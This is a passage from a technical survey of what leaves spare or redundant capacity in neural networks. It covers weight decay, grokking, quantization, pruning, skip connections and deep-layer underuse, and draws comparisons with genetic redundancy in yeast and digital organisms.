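Noise might instead favour redundancy by steering training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Repeated disturbances to the weights should push a network out of a sharp minimum sooner than a flat one. Chen and colleagues cite several theoretical studies of this idea, including work by Xie and colleagues that links the rate of escape to the curvature of the loss. Biologists make a similar argument about genomes that tolerate mutation.

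Copies make the minimum flatter in three-weight chains, but not in shorter ones. Flatness can be measured by taking the loss to be half the squared error and adding up its curvature in the direction of every weight. If small, independent random disturbances hit all the weights, the average rise in the loss is proportional to this total. Going from one chain to two lowers the total from 3 to 2.38 for three-weight chains, leaves it at 2 for two-weight chains, and raises it from 1 to 2 for single weights. This is the reverse of the pattern for weight decay, so noise could favour separate copies in deep networks where decay penalizes them.

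The main objection is that flatness depends on how the weights express a function. A chain with weights of 1 and 1 has the same output as a chain with weights of 10 and 0.1, but the total curvature is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Many real networks can be rescaled in the same way, since doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves its contribution unchanged. A sharp minimum might therefore be just a flat one with awkwardly scaled weights.

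Weight decay pushes the weights in a chain towards equal sizes. I assumed equal sizes when I compared one chain with two, so weight decay partly answers the objection.

But it doesn't determine the scale of weights that feed a normalization step. Halving all of those weights leaves the output unchanged and quadruples the curvature.

Flatness also measures how well a network tolerates small changes to many weights, whereas ablation makes a large change to a few. A network could tolerate one kind of change but not the other.

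### How training removes a superseded circuit

The clearest case of weight decay removing a working part comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) followed this in a small transformer that learned addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. The training had three phases:

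1. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training examples.
2. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built a circuit that computes the answer using waves of particular frequencies. The sum of its squared weights fell, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change.
3. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it shed the memorized solution, and its answers to new examples became accurate.

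During the second phase, the network had two ways of producing the training answers, so it was redundant on those examples. The redundancy didn't last, because the general circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same sequence on related algebraic tasks, with the sum of squared weights peaking at the end of memorization.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition in efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit can produce from weights of a given size. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, whereas a general rule needs about the same weights for any number of examples. The general circuit should therefore be more efficient only above a critical dataset size. The paper's experiments confirmed this threshold. They also confirmed a further prediction, "ungrokking",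 in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too small a dataset. Weight decay thus favours whichever circuit is more efficient on the current data, whether or not it generalizes.

The chain calculation suggests why the losing circuit disappears instead of settling at a lower strength. Suppose that one circuit produces twice the output of another for the same product of weights. If each circuit were a single weight, the weight decay penalty for a given total output would be smallest when the weaker circuit supplied a fifth of that output. If the circuits are separate chains of two or more weights, the penalty is smallest when the stronger circuit supplies all of it.

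A network can lose a circuit without the rest of it becoming less redundant. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) tracked redundancy between neurons in a network trained with a weight decay of 0.1. Redundancy fell as the neurons began to work in combination, then rose again as accuracy on new examples improved. The general solution may therefore have contained more duplication than the network did earlier in training.

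Very strong weight decay removes useful circuits too. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained a network with weight decay λ = 20 on data in which 35% of the labels were wrong. The network's accuracy on both training and new examples rose, then fell to chance as its weights shrank towards zero.

These small networks train on the same examples thousands of times, whereas large language models usually see most of their text only once. Similar competition may occur in transformers that can either look up an answer in the prompt with induction heads or recall it from their weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* cites work in which recall later replaced the induction heads when there was no weight decay, but the heads stayed strong when there was. The paper hypothesizes that efficiency explains this too.

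### Whether training rewards robustness to breakage

Weight decay would remove a backup that is never used. But McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent sometimes breaks components by accident, in which case backups would be useful during training. They call such breakage "natural dropout", stress that the idea is conjecture and list it as an open question. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, as another possible cause of backups.

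No one seems to have published a test of the conjecture. Researchers could test it by training models that differ only in how often, if at all, components are briefly disabled during training, and then measuring self-repair in each. They could also examine checkpoints saved throughout a model's training to see how often a head's contribution suddenly disappears and returns.

If accidental breakage acts like dropout, the penalty it adds is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of steps on which a component is broken. This ratio is 0.11 when p is 10%, the dropout rate in GPT-2, but 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Weight decay would also keep shrinking a backup with no other use between breakages, halving its weights about every 23,000 steps at the constant learning rate and decay used earlier.

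It is also unclear what would happen after a component broke. The gradient depends on the network as it is at that step, so training does not reinforce an intact network's ability to survive damage. Training would strengthen other parts that can perform the component's function only while it is broken. If those parts kept performing it, they would have become the primary parts, and if the original component recovered, they would no longer be needed to keep the loss low.

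Rushing and Nanda suspect that self-repair is a by-product, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that it comes from existing opposition within the network. If either is right, self-repair doesn't require breakage during training. Such opposition can survive weight decay, as it did between adjacent layers in the models that Patrawala and colleagues followed through training.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* adds some evidence on how this opposition develops. Its researchers measured the margin for the right name on the names task after each layer of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell, partly because copy-suppressing heads lowered it. The researchers then examined four of the six models at several stages of training and found that the strength of suppression broadly followed the size of this overshoot. In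 some periods both grew, in others both levelled off or declined, and in some cases both stayed weak.

We would expect this if suppression develops to correct an overshoot in ordinary use. The repair that follows when suppression weakens would then be a side effect. But the researchers only observed the training runs and didn't alter the overshoot to see whether suppression followed. Their explanation also covers only the suppressing heads. Heads that add support for the right name when others are missing seem more likely to survive because they are used on other text than because of accidental breakage, though no experiment has compared the two reasons.

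## Which training conditions leave more or less spare capacity

Besides weight decay and gradient noise, spare capacity could depend on how much text a network is trained on, how its layers are connected and what its loss penalizes. The best evidence comes from networks that differ in only one of these conditions. But large models cost so much to train that researchers often have to compare existing ones, which differ in several.

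### Rounding the weights of longer-trained models

Most work on training length uses quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values. Language models usually store a weight in 16 bits, but a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. A common method takes a group of 128 weights, spaces 16 levels evenly from the smallest to the largest, and moves each weight to a nearby level. If the group runs from −0.75 to 0.75, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. With 8 bits, the levels are about 0.006 apart.

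A network that still works well after its weights are coarsely rounded doesn't depend on their exact values. This is a kind of slack, but not spare capacity as defined here, because every weight stays in place.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 to 220 million weights on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights. They found that the loss increased by roughly

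δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. Ten times as much text therefore multiplies the damage by about 3.2, while ten times as many weights divides it by about 2.2. Each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4. When the smallest model had already seen a lot of text, training it on more made it worse after severe rounding, even though the unrounded model kept improving.

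Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found a similar pattern in published checkpoints of the Pythia models. Their formula is

δ = 0.017 · D^0.53 / (N^0.23 · P^5.50)

so ten times as much text multiplies the damage by about 3.4. They also predicted how much text a model could see before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2, which cuts the probability of the right token by nearly a fifth:

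| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,440 |
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 640 |
| 70 billion | 17.3 trillion | 250 |
| 405 billion | 48.5 trillion | 120 |

A larger model can be trained on more text before it reaches this level of damage, but on less text per weight, so the number of tokens per weight is only a rough guide. All four rows are extrapolations, because Ouyang and colleagues fitted the formula to Pythia checkpoints trained on at most 206 billion tokens. The last two rows are also extrapolations in model size, because the largest of those models had 12 billion weights.

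Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same disturbance does more harm. If so, damage from rounding the weights would be a sign that the network had used up some of its spare capacity.

### The learning rate as a rival explanation

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that these studies confused the effect of more text with the effect of a falling learning rate. A later checkpoint has seen more text, and it usually also has a lower learning rate.

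The effects of training length and learning rate can be separated in SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights. Its engineers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it quickly. Rounding damage rose early in training, stayed roughly level through the long constant period, and jumped when the learning rate fell.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own transformer with 160 million weights. They lowered the learning rate at different points, so that training ended after between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. Rounding to 4 bits damaged all the resulting models by a similar amount, whereas the formula from Ouyang and colleagues predicts that the damage more than triples over that range.

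They also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, damage increased with the amount of training text, as before. When the rate stayed constant until near the end, damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and didn't grow in the one with 160 million. Kumar and colleagues had also found an increase when they tried a second schedule on their smallest model, but the learning rate fell throughout that schedule too. The amount of text may therefore have some effect of its own, but a much smaller one than the formulas imply.

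Among models with about the same loss before rounding, rounding did less damage to those trained at a higher learning rate. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage, but by less. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced it enough that, after 3-bit rounding, an averaged model performed better than every model whose learning rate had been lowered.

One possible explanation is the curvature of the loss. In the 160-million-weight model, the total curvature stayed roughly stable while the learning rate was constant, then rose abruptly as the learning rate fell, much as the rounding damage did. If rounding a weight raises the loss by ½ · h · (error)², where h is the curvature, a rounding error of 0.05 raises the loss by 0.0125 when h is 10 and by 0.125 when h is 100.

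The pruning score of Le Cun and his co-authors, ½ · h · w², also depends on curvature (h), so many weights should be more damaging to delete at a sharper minimum. But a weight that never affects the loss has zero curvature throughout. A falling learning rate could therefore greatly increase the damage from rounding without changing the number of idle weights.

### Outlying weights and activations

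Rounding damage could also come from a few unusually large values. In the earlier example, the levels were 0.1 apart because the weights ran from −0.75 to 0.75. If one weight in the group were 3 instead, the levels would have to cover −0.75 to 3 and would be 0.25 apart. Rounding to the nearest level could then change any other weight by up to 0.125, rather than 0.05, even though the network had no less spare capacity.

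Some evidence supports this explanation. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using a method meant to prevent extreme activations. 4-bit rounding harmed this model much less than it harmed a model trained with Adam, the usual optimizer. But Park and colleagues changed both the optimizer and parts of the architecture, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

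*Beyond Outliers* (2025) reports that higher learning rates increased the ratio of the largest to the median value entering a layer, a measure of outliers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates reduced rounding damage. Together, these results at most suggest that outliers are not the main cause of rounding damage, because the two studies trained different models.

In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) looked for outlying weights in Pythia-160M, which has 154 published checkpoints. After 70,000 training steps, 4-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity by 11%. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, it raised perplexity by 517%. Rounding to 8 bits never raised it by as much as 1%. The outliers were shrinking during much of the increase in 4-bit damage. Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, peaked at 27.9 around step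 87,000 and fell to 3.3 by the end.

Outlying weights therefore can't explain the late damage in this model, but outlying activations might, since a large activation magnifies any rounding error in the weight it multiplies. Armstrong attributes the damage to weight updates that continued after the unrounded model had stopped improving. The unrounded model had become slightly worse, with perplexity rising from 33.4 to 35.3, so something else may have gone wrong in the training run.

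### Other kinds of damage

If longer training uses up spare capacity, networks should also become less tolerant of other disturbances. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) damaged Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights in several ways. They left out checkpoints after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable. This apparent instability casts doubt on the largest of Armstrong's figures.

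They compared the damage with a measure of how much freedom the weights have. Suppose that moving two weights away from their trained values raises the loss by w₁² + w₂². The settings that raise it by no more than ε fill a circle whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss rises by w₁² alone, the settings fill a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, which is much larger when ε is small. In general the volume shrinks roughly as

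V ∝ ε^λ

so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A network with d weights then needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the added loss below ε.

A low λ can mean that some weights do nothing, or that a change in one weight can offset a change in another. In the earlier toy network whose output depended only on the sum of two weights, λ is also ½, even though deleting either weight did damage. So λ measures how constrained the weights are, not how many can be removed.

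As training went on, estimates of λ rose in most of the models, and so did the number of levels needed to keep rounding from raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the relationship between the two was almost perfectly linear. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that rise over time tend to correlate.

Urdshals and colleagues also compressed the models by replacing large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Later checkpoints mostly tolerated less of this compression, although the trend levelled off in the largest model. Later checkpoints also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight's size. These tests used checkpoints from a single training run per model, so the falling learning rate could again be responsible.

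Their closest test of spare capacity was to delete attention heads at random and retrain the model for 1,000 steps. The results were so irregular that the researchers didn't compare them with λ. Tolerance of small changes throughout a network may therefore fall steadily without any clear trend in how many of its parts can be removed.

In a related result, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that changing the weights of different checkpoints by the same amount caused the models with longer pretraining to lose more of what they had learned.

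### Pruning models with different amounts of training

Pruning tests spare capacity more directly. *CAST* (2025) estimates how much retraining LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B would each need after pruning to match their original performance. The amount rose roughly in proportion to the number of tokens per weight in the original training. LLaMA3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight and LLaMA2-7B on fewer than 300.

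This fits the suggestion by Gromov and colleagues that models with less training for their size have more redundant weights. But a trend across three models is weak evidence, especially as LLaMA 3 also differs from LLaMA 2 in its training data. The need for more retraining also doesn't show that the deleted weights were in use, because a model that reached a lower loss through longer training has a loss that is harder to get back to.

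*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that neither size nor length of training alone could account for differences in how well twelve models withstood pruning. Pruning 30% of the weights raised the loss on mathematics by only 0.01 in OLMo-3-32B, which is within the measurement noise, but by 4.0 in Gemma-3-27B. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 withstood pruning better than the 27-billion-weight one.

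The loss can also be a misleading measure of what pruning does. Removing half or more of the weights with the Wanda method lowered the loss on question answering in both models tested, but it seems unlikely that all the deleted weights were harmful.

A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text, finish them all with the same learning-rate schedule, and count how many weights or heads each could lose without retraining. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they rounded the weights instead of deleting them.

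### How full a network is

Longer training might also use up spare capacity by filling the network with facts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimated how much a network can hold by training GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people. The researchers generated every detail at random, so they knew how much information the text contained. For example, a university picked at random from 256 carries 8 bits.

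The models stored up to about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with seven billion weights could hold roughly 14 billion bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, even in models near the limit, so a network full of facts still doesn't use the full precision of its weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits per weight.

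Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. They then measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. Their figure covers everything the model had memorized about its training data, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts.

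At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. LLaMA3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so storing one bit from every 500 or so tokens would fill it. A lack of material to learn therefore doesn't explain any spare parts in such a model.

Small image classifiers can have much more capacity relative to their training data than large language models do. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten categories, so even random labels would contain only about 166,000 bits. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If it could store 2 bits in each, it could memorize the labels more than 100 times over. This is only a rough comparison, because image classifiers don't store information in the same way as language models. Still, such a classifier has room for many copies of the same feature, while a language model trained on trillions of tokens would give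 up more by making them.

These figures are upper limits, and a real model may store much less. Most facts in ordinary text appear far fewer than 1,000 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store less when they see facts less often. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized less about individual texts and learned more about general patterns. Longer training can therefore change what the weights store without increasing how much they store. Even a full network would have spare capacity on a test that used only some of what it had stored.

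### Skip connections

Architecture has a clearer effect on whether an engineer can delete whole layers. In a transformer or a ResNet, skip connections carry the running total around each block of layers to the next block. Without skip connections, each layer's output goes only to the next layer.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie compared networks with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer from VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting almost any single block from a 110-layer ResNet, which has them, had little effect, though deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image did somewhat more damage. The ResNet's error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks.

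"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" counts the paths from input to output to explain why a ResNet usually still works after losing a block. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so a network with three blocks has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and deleting one block leaves four of them intact. VGG has a single path, so deleting any layer breaks it. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 blocks and 2⁵⁴ paths. During training, most of its gradient came from fairly short paths, which passed through only a small part of the network.

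The paths overlap heavily, so half of them surviving doesn't mean that half of the network duplicated the other half. If a ResNet block is deleted, the next block still receives nearly its normal input, but if a VGG layer is deleted, the next layer receives features unlike those it was trained on. Skip connections therefore make a layer easier to remove, whether or not another layer does the same job. They may not explain the whole difference, because VGG also had far fewer layers, and each layer in a shallow network probably does a larger share of the work.

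### Deep layers that contribute little

In large language models, the later layers are often the easiest to delete. This could mean that they serve as backups, but it could also mean that training left them underused.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream, relative to the stream's size, than layers in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later layers and on the prediction. The study found no sign that the models used more of their layers to combine intermediate answers when questions required more steps of reasoning.

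They then trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deeper model from that of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative position matched best, such as the halfway points of the two models. The deeper model seemed to spread much the same computation over more layers. That would make each layer's contribution smaller, so removing one would do less damage, without any layer duplicating another.

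*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of deep layers to normalization. Most language models normalize the copy of the residual stream that enters each attention or MLP block, but not the stream itself, so the stream tends to grow as layers add to it.

Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After four layers the residual stream has length √4 = 2, and the next layer turns it by about 27 degrees. After 100 layers it has length 10, and the next layer turns it by about 6 degrees. The block influence score used by Men and colleagues would fall from 0.11 to 0.005, even though both layers added vectors of the same length. The stream can grow faster in real models. Sun and colleagues show that this growth can make a deep layer pass on its input almost unchanged, which also gives training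 little scope to improve the layer.

To limit the growth, they multiply the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. They trained models with and without this change, at sizes from 130 million to one billion weights. The changed models predicted text better. Deleting their deeper layers also did more damage, so these layers had become more useful.

This experiment changes one condition at a time, and its results count against the idea that the deep layers are a valuable reserve. If those layers had been protecting the model from failures during training, increasing their contribution might have made training worse. The weak layers look more like capacity that training failed to use. But they still contribute something, since deleting them from large models raises the loss on ordinary text and harms mathematical reasoning.

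### Training that puts a price on weights

Ordinary training doesn't charge a network for having more nonzero weights. Weight decay penalizes their squares, so it can even favour splitting one large weight into several small ones. Other penalties treat copies differently. Suppose that a signal can pass through one weight of 1 or through two parallel weights of ½:

| Penalty | One weight of 1 | Two weights of ½ |
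|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Number of nonzero weights | 1 | 2 |

Only the last penalty, which counts nonzero weights, is higher with the copy than without it. Gradient descent can't reduce this count directly, because a small change to a nonzero weight leaves the count the same, so researchers usually delete weights at intervals during training.

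*The Journey Matters* (2025) describes how such pruning affects the final loss. The usual formula for a language model's loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The same formula works for a model that shrinks during training if N is replaced by the average number of weights over the run. Suppose that a model spends half its training with one billion weights and the other half with 500 million. Its average is 750 million, so it should match an ordinary model of that size trained on the same text, even though it ends up with a third fewer weights.

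An ordinary model of 750 million weights therefore has more weights than its performance requires. But the smaller model reached the same performance only by starting out larger. Some of the extra weights seem to help a network learn and then become unnecessary, which is also how Frankle and Carbin interpreted their lottery tickets.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They limited each neuron to a few connections to make the models easier to understand.

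Researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks, such as ending quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They used mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average values, on everything outside the circuit. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

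In the quotation-mark task, the sparse model's small circuit worked with the rest of the model ablated. Deleting the circuit's few connections made the model fail, so no other part could take over the whole task. Other parts might still compensate partially, and the circuit itself could contain two parts that do the same job. An ordinary model's circuit may also be larger because it divides the work among many neurons, not because it contains copies. No one seems to have published a direct comparison of self-repair in sparse and ordinary models with the same loss.

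With the total number of weights fixed, sparser models, which have fewer nonzero weights, predicted text less well. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed recovered some of the lost performance. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently. An ordinary model can thus contain many weights that its final function doesn't need and still reach that function with less computation than a sparse model would.

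### The conditions compared

Strength of evidence in this table refers to the effect on spare capacity. The evidence for that effect is sometimes weaker than the evidence for the effect researchers measured.

| Condition | Effect on spare capacity | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training text per weight | Probably less | Rounding, noise, retraining after pruning | Weak, because other conditions usually changed too |
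| Lowering the learning rate | Unknown, but less tolerance of rounding | Rounding | Weak, though strong for rounding itself |
| Seeing each fact more often | Less unused storage | Bits stored per weight | Moderate, from invented biographies |
| Skip connections | More removable layers | Deleting single layers | Strong, though the networks also differed in depth |
| Usual normalization in deep transformers | More layers that contribute little | Deleting layers, with and without rescaling | Moderate, from models of up to a billion weights |
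| Pruning during training | Less | Loss compared with average number of weights | Moderate |
| Strict limit on nonzero weights | Less | Size of circuits, deleting connections | Moderate, from small models |
| Dropout | More copies in small networks, little change in ResNet50 | Shared information, probes, deleting neurons | Mixed |
| Greater width | More | Deleting neurons, probes | Strong for image classifiers |
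| Stronger weight decay | Fewer unused parts, but sometimes more copies | Size of weights, correlations between neurons | Mixed |

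## How the comparison with natural selection holds up

Organisms seem to have many genes that they can do without, although many biologists expected redundancy to be short-lived. If two genes do exactly the same job, a mutation that disables one of them doesn't harm the organism. Selection can't remove such a mutation, so it can spread by chance until every member of the population has only one working copy. Similarly, weight decay should slowly erase a part of a network that the loss never depends on.

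### Genes that yeast can live without

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* describes how a group of laboratories deleted them one at a time and found that the cells survived about 5,000 of the deletions. Bacteria seem to need an even smaller share of their genes. *Evolution of ribonuclease H genes in prokaryotes* cites deletion experiments in two species, in which only about 300 of 4,000 genes were indispensable.

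However, surviving in a laboratory is an easy test. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, note that about 80% of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, a broth that supplies most of what the cells need. They ran 1,144 growth tests on the deletion strains under chemical or environmental stress, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one test.

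*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) later combined 14,495 published experiments on the deletion strains. Deleting virtually any gene had a strong effect in at least one experiment, but for the median gene this happened in only 0.6% of experiments. An effect counted as strong if it was more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. If the measurements followed a bell curve, a harmless deletion would pass that threshold by chance in about 0.27% of experiments, or about 20 of the 7,700 that measured growth. One such result is therefore weak evidence that a gene matters.

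Strains that can't make the amino acid tryptophan are a more convincing example. They were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, and Turco and colleagues suggest that these chemicals interfere with how cells take up or use tryptophan. A cell doesn't appear to need the genes for making tryptophan while it can get enough from its food.

The same caution applies to pruning, because layers that a language model can lose without harming its multiple-choice scores may still matter for mathematics or for writing summaries. Researchers have tested pruned models on far fewer tasks than the thousands of environments used to test yeast, so we don't know what share of the removable weights matter for some other task.

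### Backups for parts that fail

Nowak, Boerlijst, Cooke and Maynard Smith (1997), in *Evolution of genetic redundancy*, modelled when two genes that do the same job can both persist. Redundancy was stable in three of their four cases. In one of these, a gene sometimes fails while an organism is developing, even though its DNA is intact. A second gene is useful then, and selection can preserve it if these failures are more common than mutations.

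We can derive a simple version of the condition for a population that reproduces without sex. Suppose that either gene is enough on its own, that each fails in a fraction ε of individuals, and that an individual dies if it has no working gene. The chance of survival is 1 − ε² with two genes and 1 − ε with one. But the extra gene can also mutate, which disables it in a fraction u of offspring. Individuals with both genes hold their own if

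(1 − u)(1 − ε²) > 1 − ε

which simplifies to

u < ε/(1 + ε)

Since ε is small, this condition is almost the same as u < ε. If each gene fails during development in one individual in 10,000 (ε) and mutation disables it in one in a million (u), the second gene lasts. If the genes never fail during development, ε is zero and the population eventually loses the second gene, no matter how useful it would have been to an individual without the first.

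In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, researchers gave *E. coli* either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, then put the bacteria through several rounds of mutation and selection. The populations with two copies tolerated mutations better and became more diverse. But mutations soon disabled one of the copies, which may be why fluorescence didn't evolve any faster in these populations than in those with one copy.

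Dropout gives training a direct counterpart to these failures. At a rate of 10%, it disables each activation far more often than weight decay could erase a backup, and small networks trained with dropout contain more copies. OpenAI also applied dropout to attention weights when training the first GPT model. If it did the same for GPT-2, a name mover head that relied on one earlier word would have lost access to that word about a tenth of the time during training, and each loss would have been close to ablating the head.

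Without dropout, the evidence is much weaker. The accidental breakage that McGrath and colleagues proposed would be a counterpart, but it remains a conjecture.

A milder kind of failure certainly happens in ordinary training. An intact component can be wrong on some inputs, and a second component that is right on those inputs lowers the loss. Wide image classifiers give good evidence of this, since they contain groups of neurons with nearly independent errors. For attention heads, there is no evidence yet on whether the backups help with sentences where the name movers are intact but copy the wrong name.

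### Parts with jobs of their own

Some duplicate genes have stayed redundant for tens of millions of years. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, measured the growth of strains that lacked one or both genes of a duplicated pair. They found substantial redundancy in genes that had duplicated about 100 million years ago. *Combinatorial RNA interference in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that in 11% of the duplicate pairs tested in this small worm, silencing both genes caused a defect that silencing either one did not. Some of these pairs had kept their shared function for more than 80 million years.

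Turco and colleagues' data also suggest that duplicate genes protect yeast against the effects of gene deletion. Genes whose deletion had strong effects in many experiments were more likely to lack a duplicate than genes whose deletion rarely mattered.

Selection might preserve both genes in a pair because each also has a function of its own. A mutation that destroys either gene is then harmful, and the ability to cover for the other gene can survive as a side effect. Another of the models by Nowak and his co-authors works roughly like this. However, Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, studied about 500 pairs and found that duplicates could compensate for each other only if their functions overlapped. Several earlier studies had reported little overlap between such pairs.

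Structurally different parts can perform the same function, which Edelman and Gally (2001) call degeneracy in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter sequences specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy exists at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that natural selection requires it and inevitably produces it.

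Metabolism is another example, because a cell can often make the same substance by different routes. According to *Spurious transcription factor binding*, up to about 45% of the metabolic reactions in *E. coli* and yeast can, under several diets, be removed one at a time with little effect on the production of any cell component.

Backup heads resemble degenerate parts more than duplicates. Their inputs differ from those of the name mover heads, and they serve other functions on other text. The matched neurons that Chen and colleagues found in image classifiers are much closer to true duplicates.

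This is a good match between networks and organisms, but the evidence is observational and comes mainly from one small model. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without the kinds of text on which the backups perform their other functions. If those functions preserve the backups, the model trained without that text should compensate less when the name movers are removed.

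### Parts too cheap to remove

A cell spends energy copying a gene, and often reading it, even if the gene does nothing useful. Selection can remove the gene for that reason only if the wasted energy reduces the number of offspring enough to outweigh chance. The threshold is a reduction of roughly 1/N, where N is the effective size of the population. If an extra gene reduces the number of offspring by one in 100,000, selection would hardly affect it in a population of 10,000, but would tend to remove it in a population of ten million.

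Even if a gene is too small a burden for natural selection to remove, mutations continue to damage it until it eventually stops working. A small burden alone can therefore explain why genomes contain broken remnants of genes, but not why they contain working backups.

Idle parts of a network carry even less of a penalty. Once an engineer has fixed the architecture, every layer runs on every input, whether or not it is useful, and idle parts add to the loss only through weight decay. Fairly good evidence that training leaves such capacity underused comes from Sun and colleagues, who made later layers more useful by changing the normalization.

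The comparison is weaker for the origin of the spare parts. A genome has to gain a duplicate gene before selection can keep or lose it, whereas a network has all its neurons and layers from the start, and some of them may never have learned to do anything. The fact that unused parts do little harm can therefore explain why a layer is removable, but not why another layer responds to its removal.

### Robustness favoured by noise

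The clearest evidence that selection can favour robustness for its own sake comes from digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete to reproduce. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues started a pair of populations from each of 40 different ancestors. One population in each pair evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other.

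In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less. Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, compared the faster programs to a group on a "high and narrow peak".

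A simple formula shows how the slower program can win. Suppose that a program copies itself at rate w, that each copy has U mutations on average, and that a fraction h of mutations are fatal. The population then grows at a rate proportional to

w · e^(−Uh)

In this example, the fast program has a w of 1.5 and an h of 0.8, and the slow one has a w of 1 and an h of 0.4. With 0.5 mutations per copy, the fast program scores 1.01 and the slow one 0.82. With two mutations per copy, the fast program scores 0.30 and the slow one 0.45. The scores are equal at about one mutation per copy, and above that rate the slow program scores higher.

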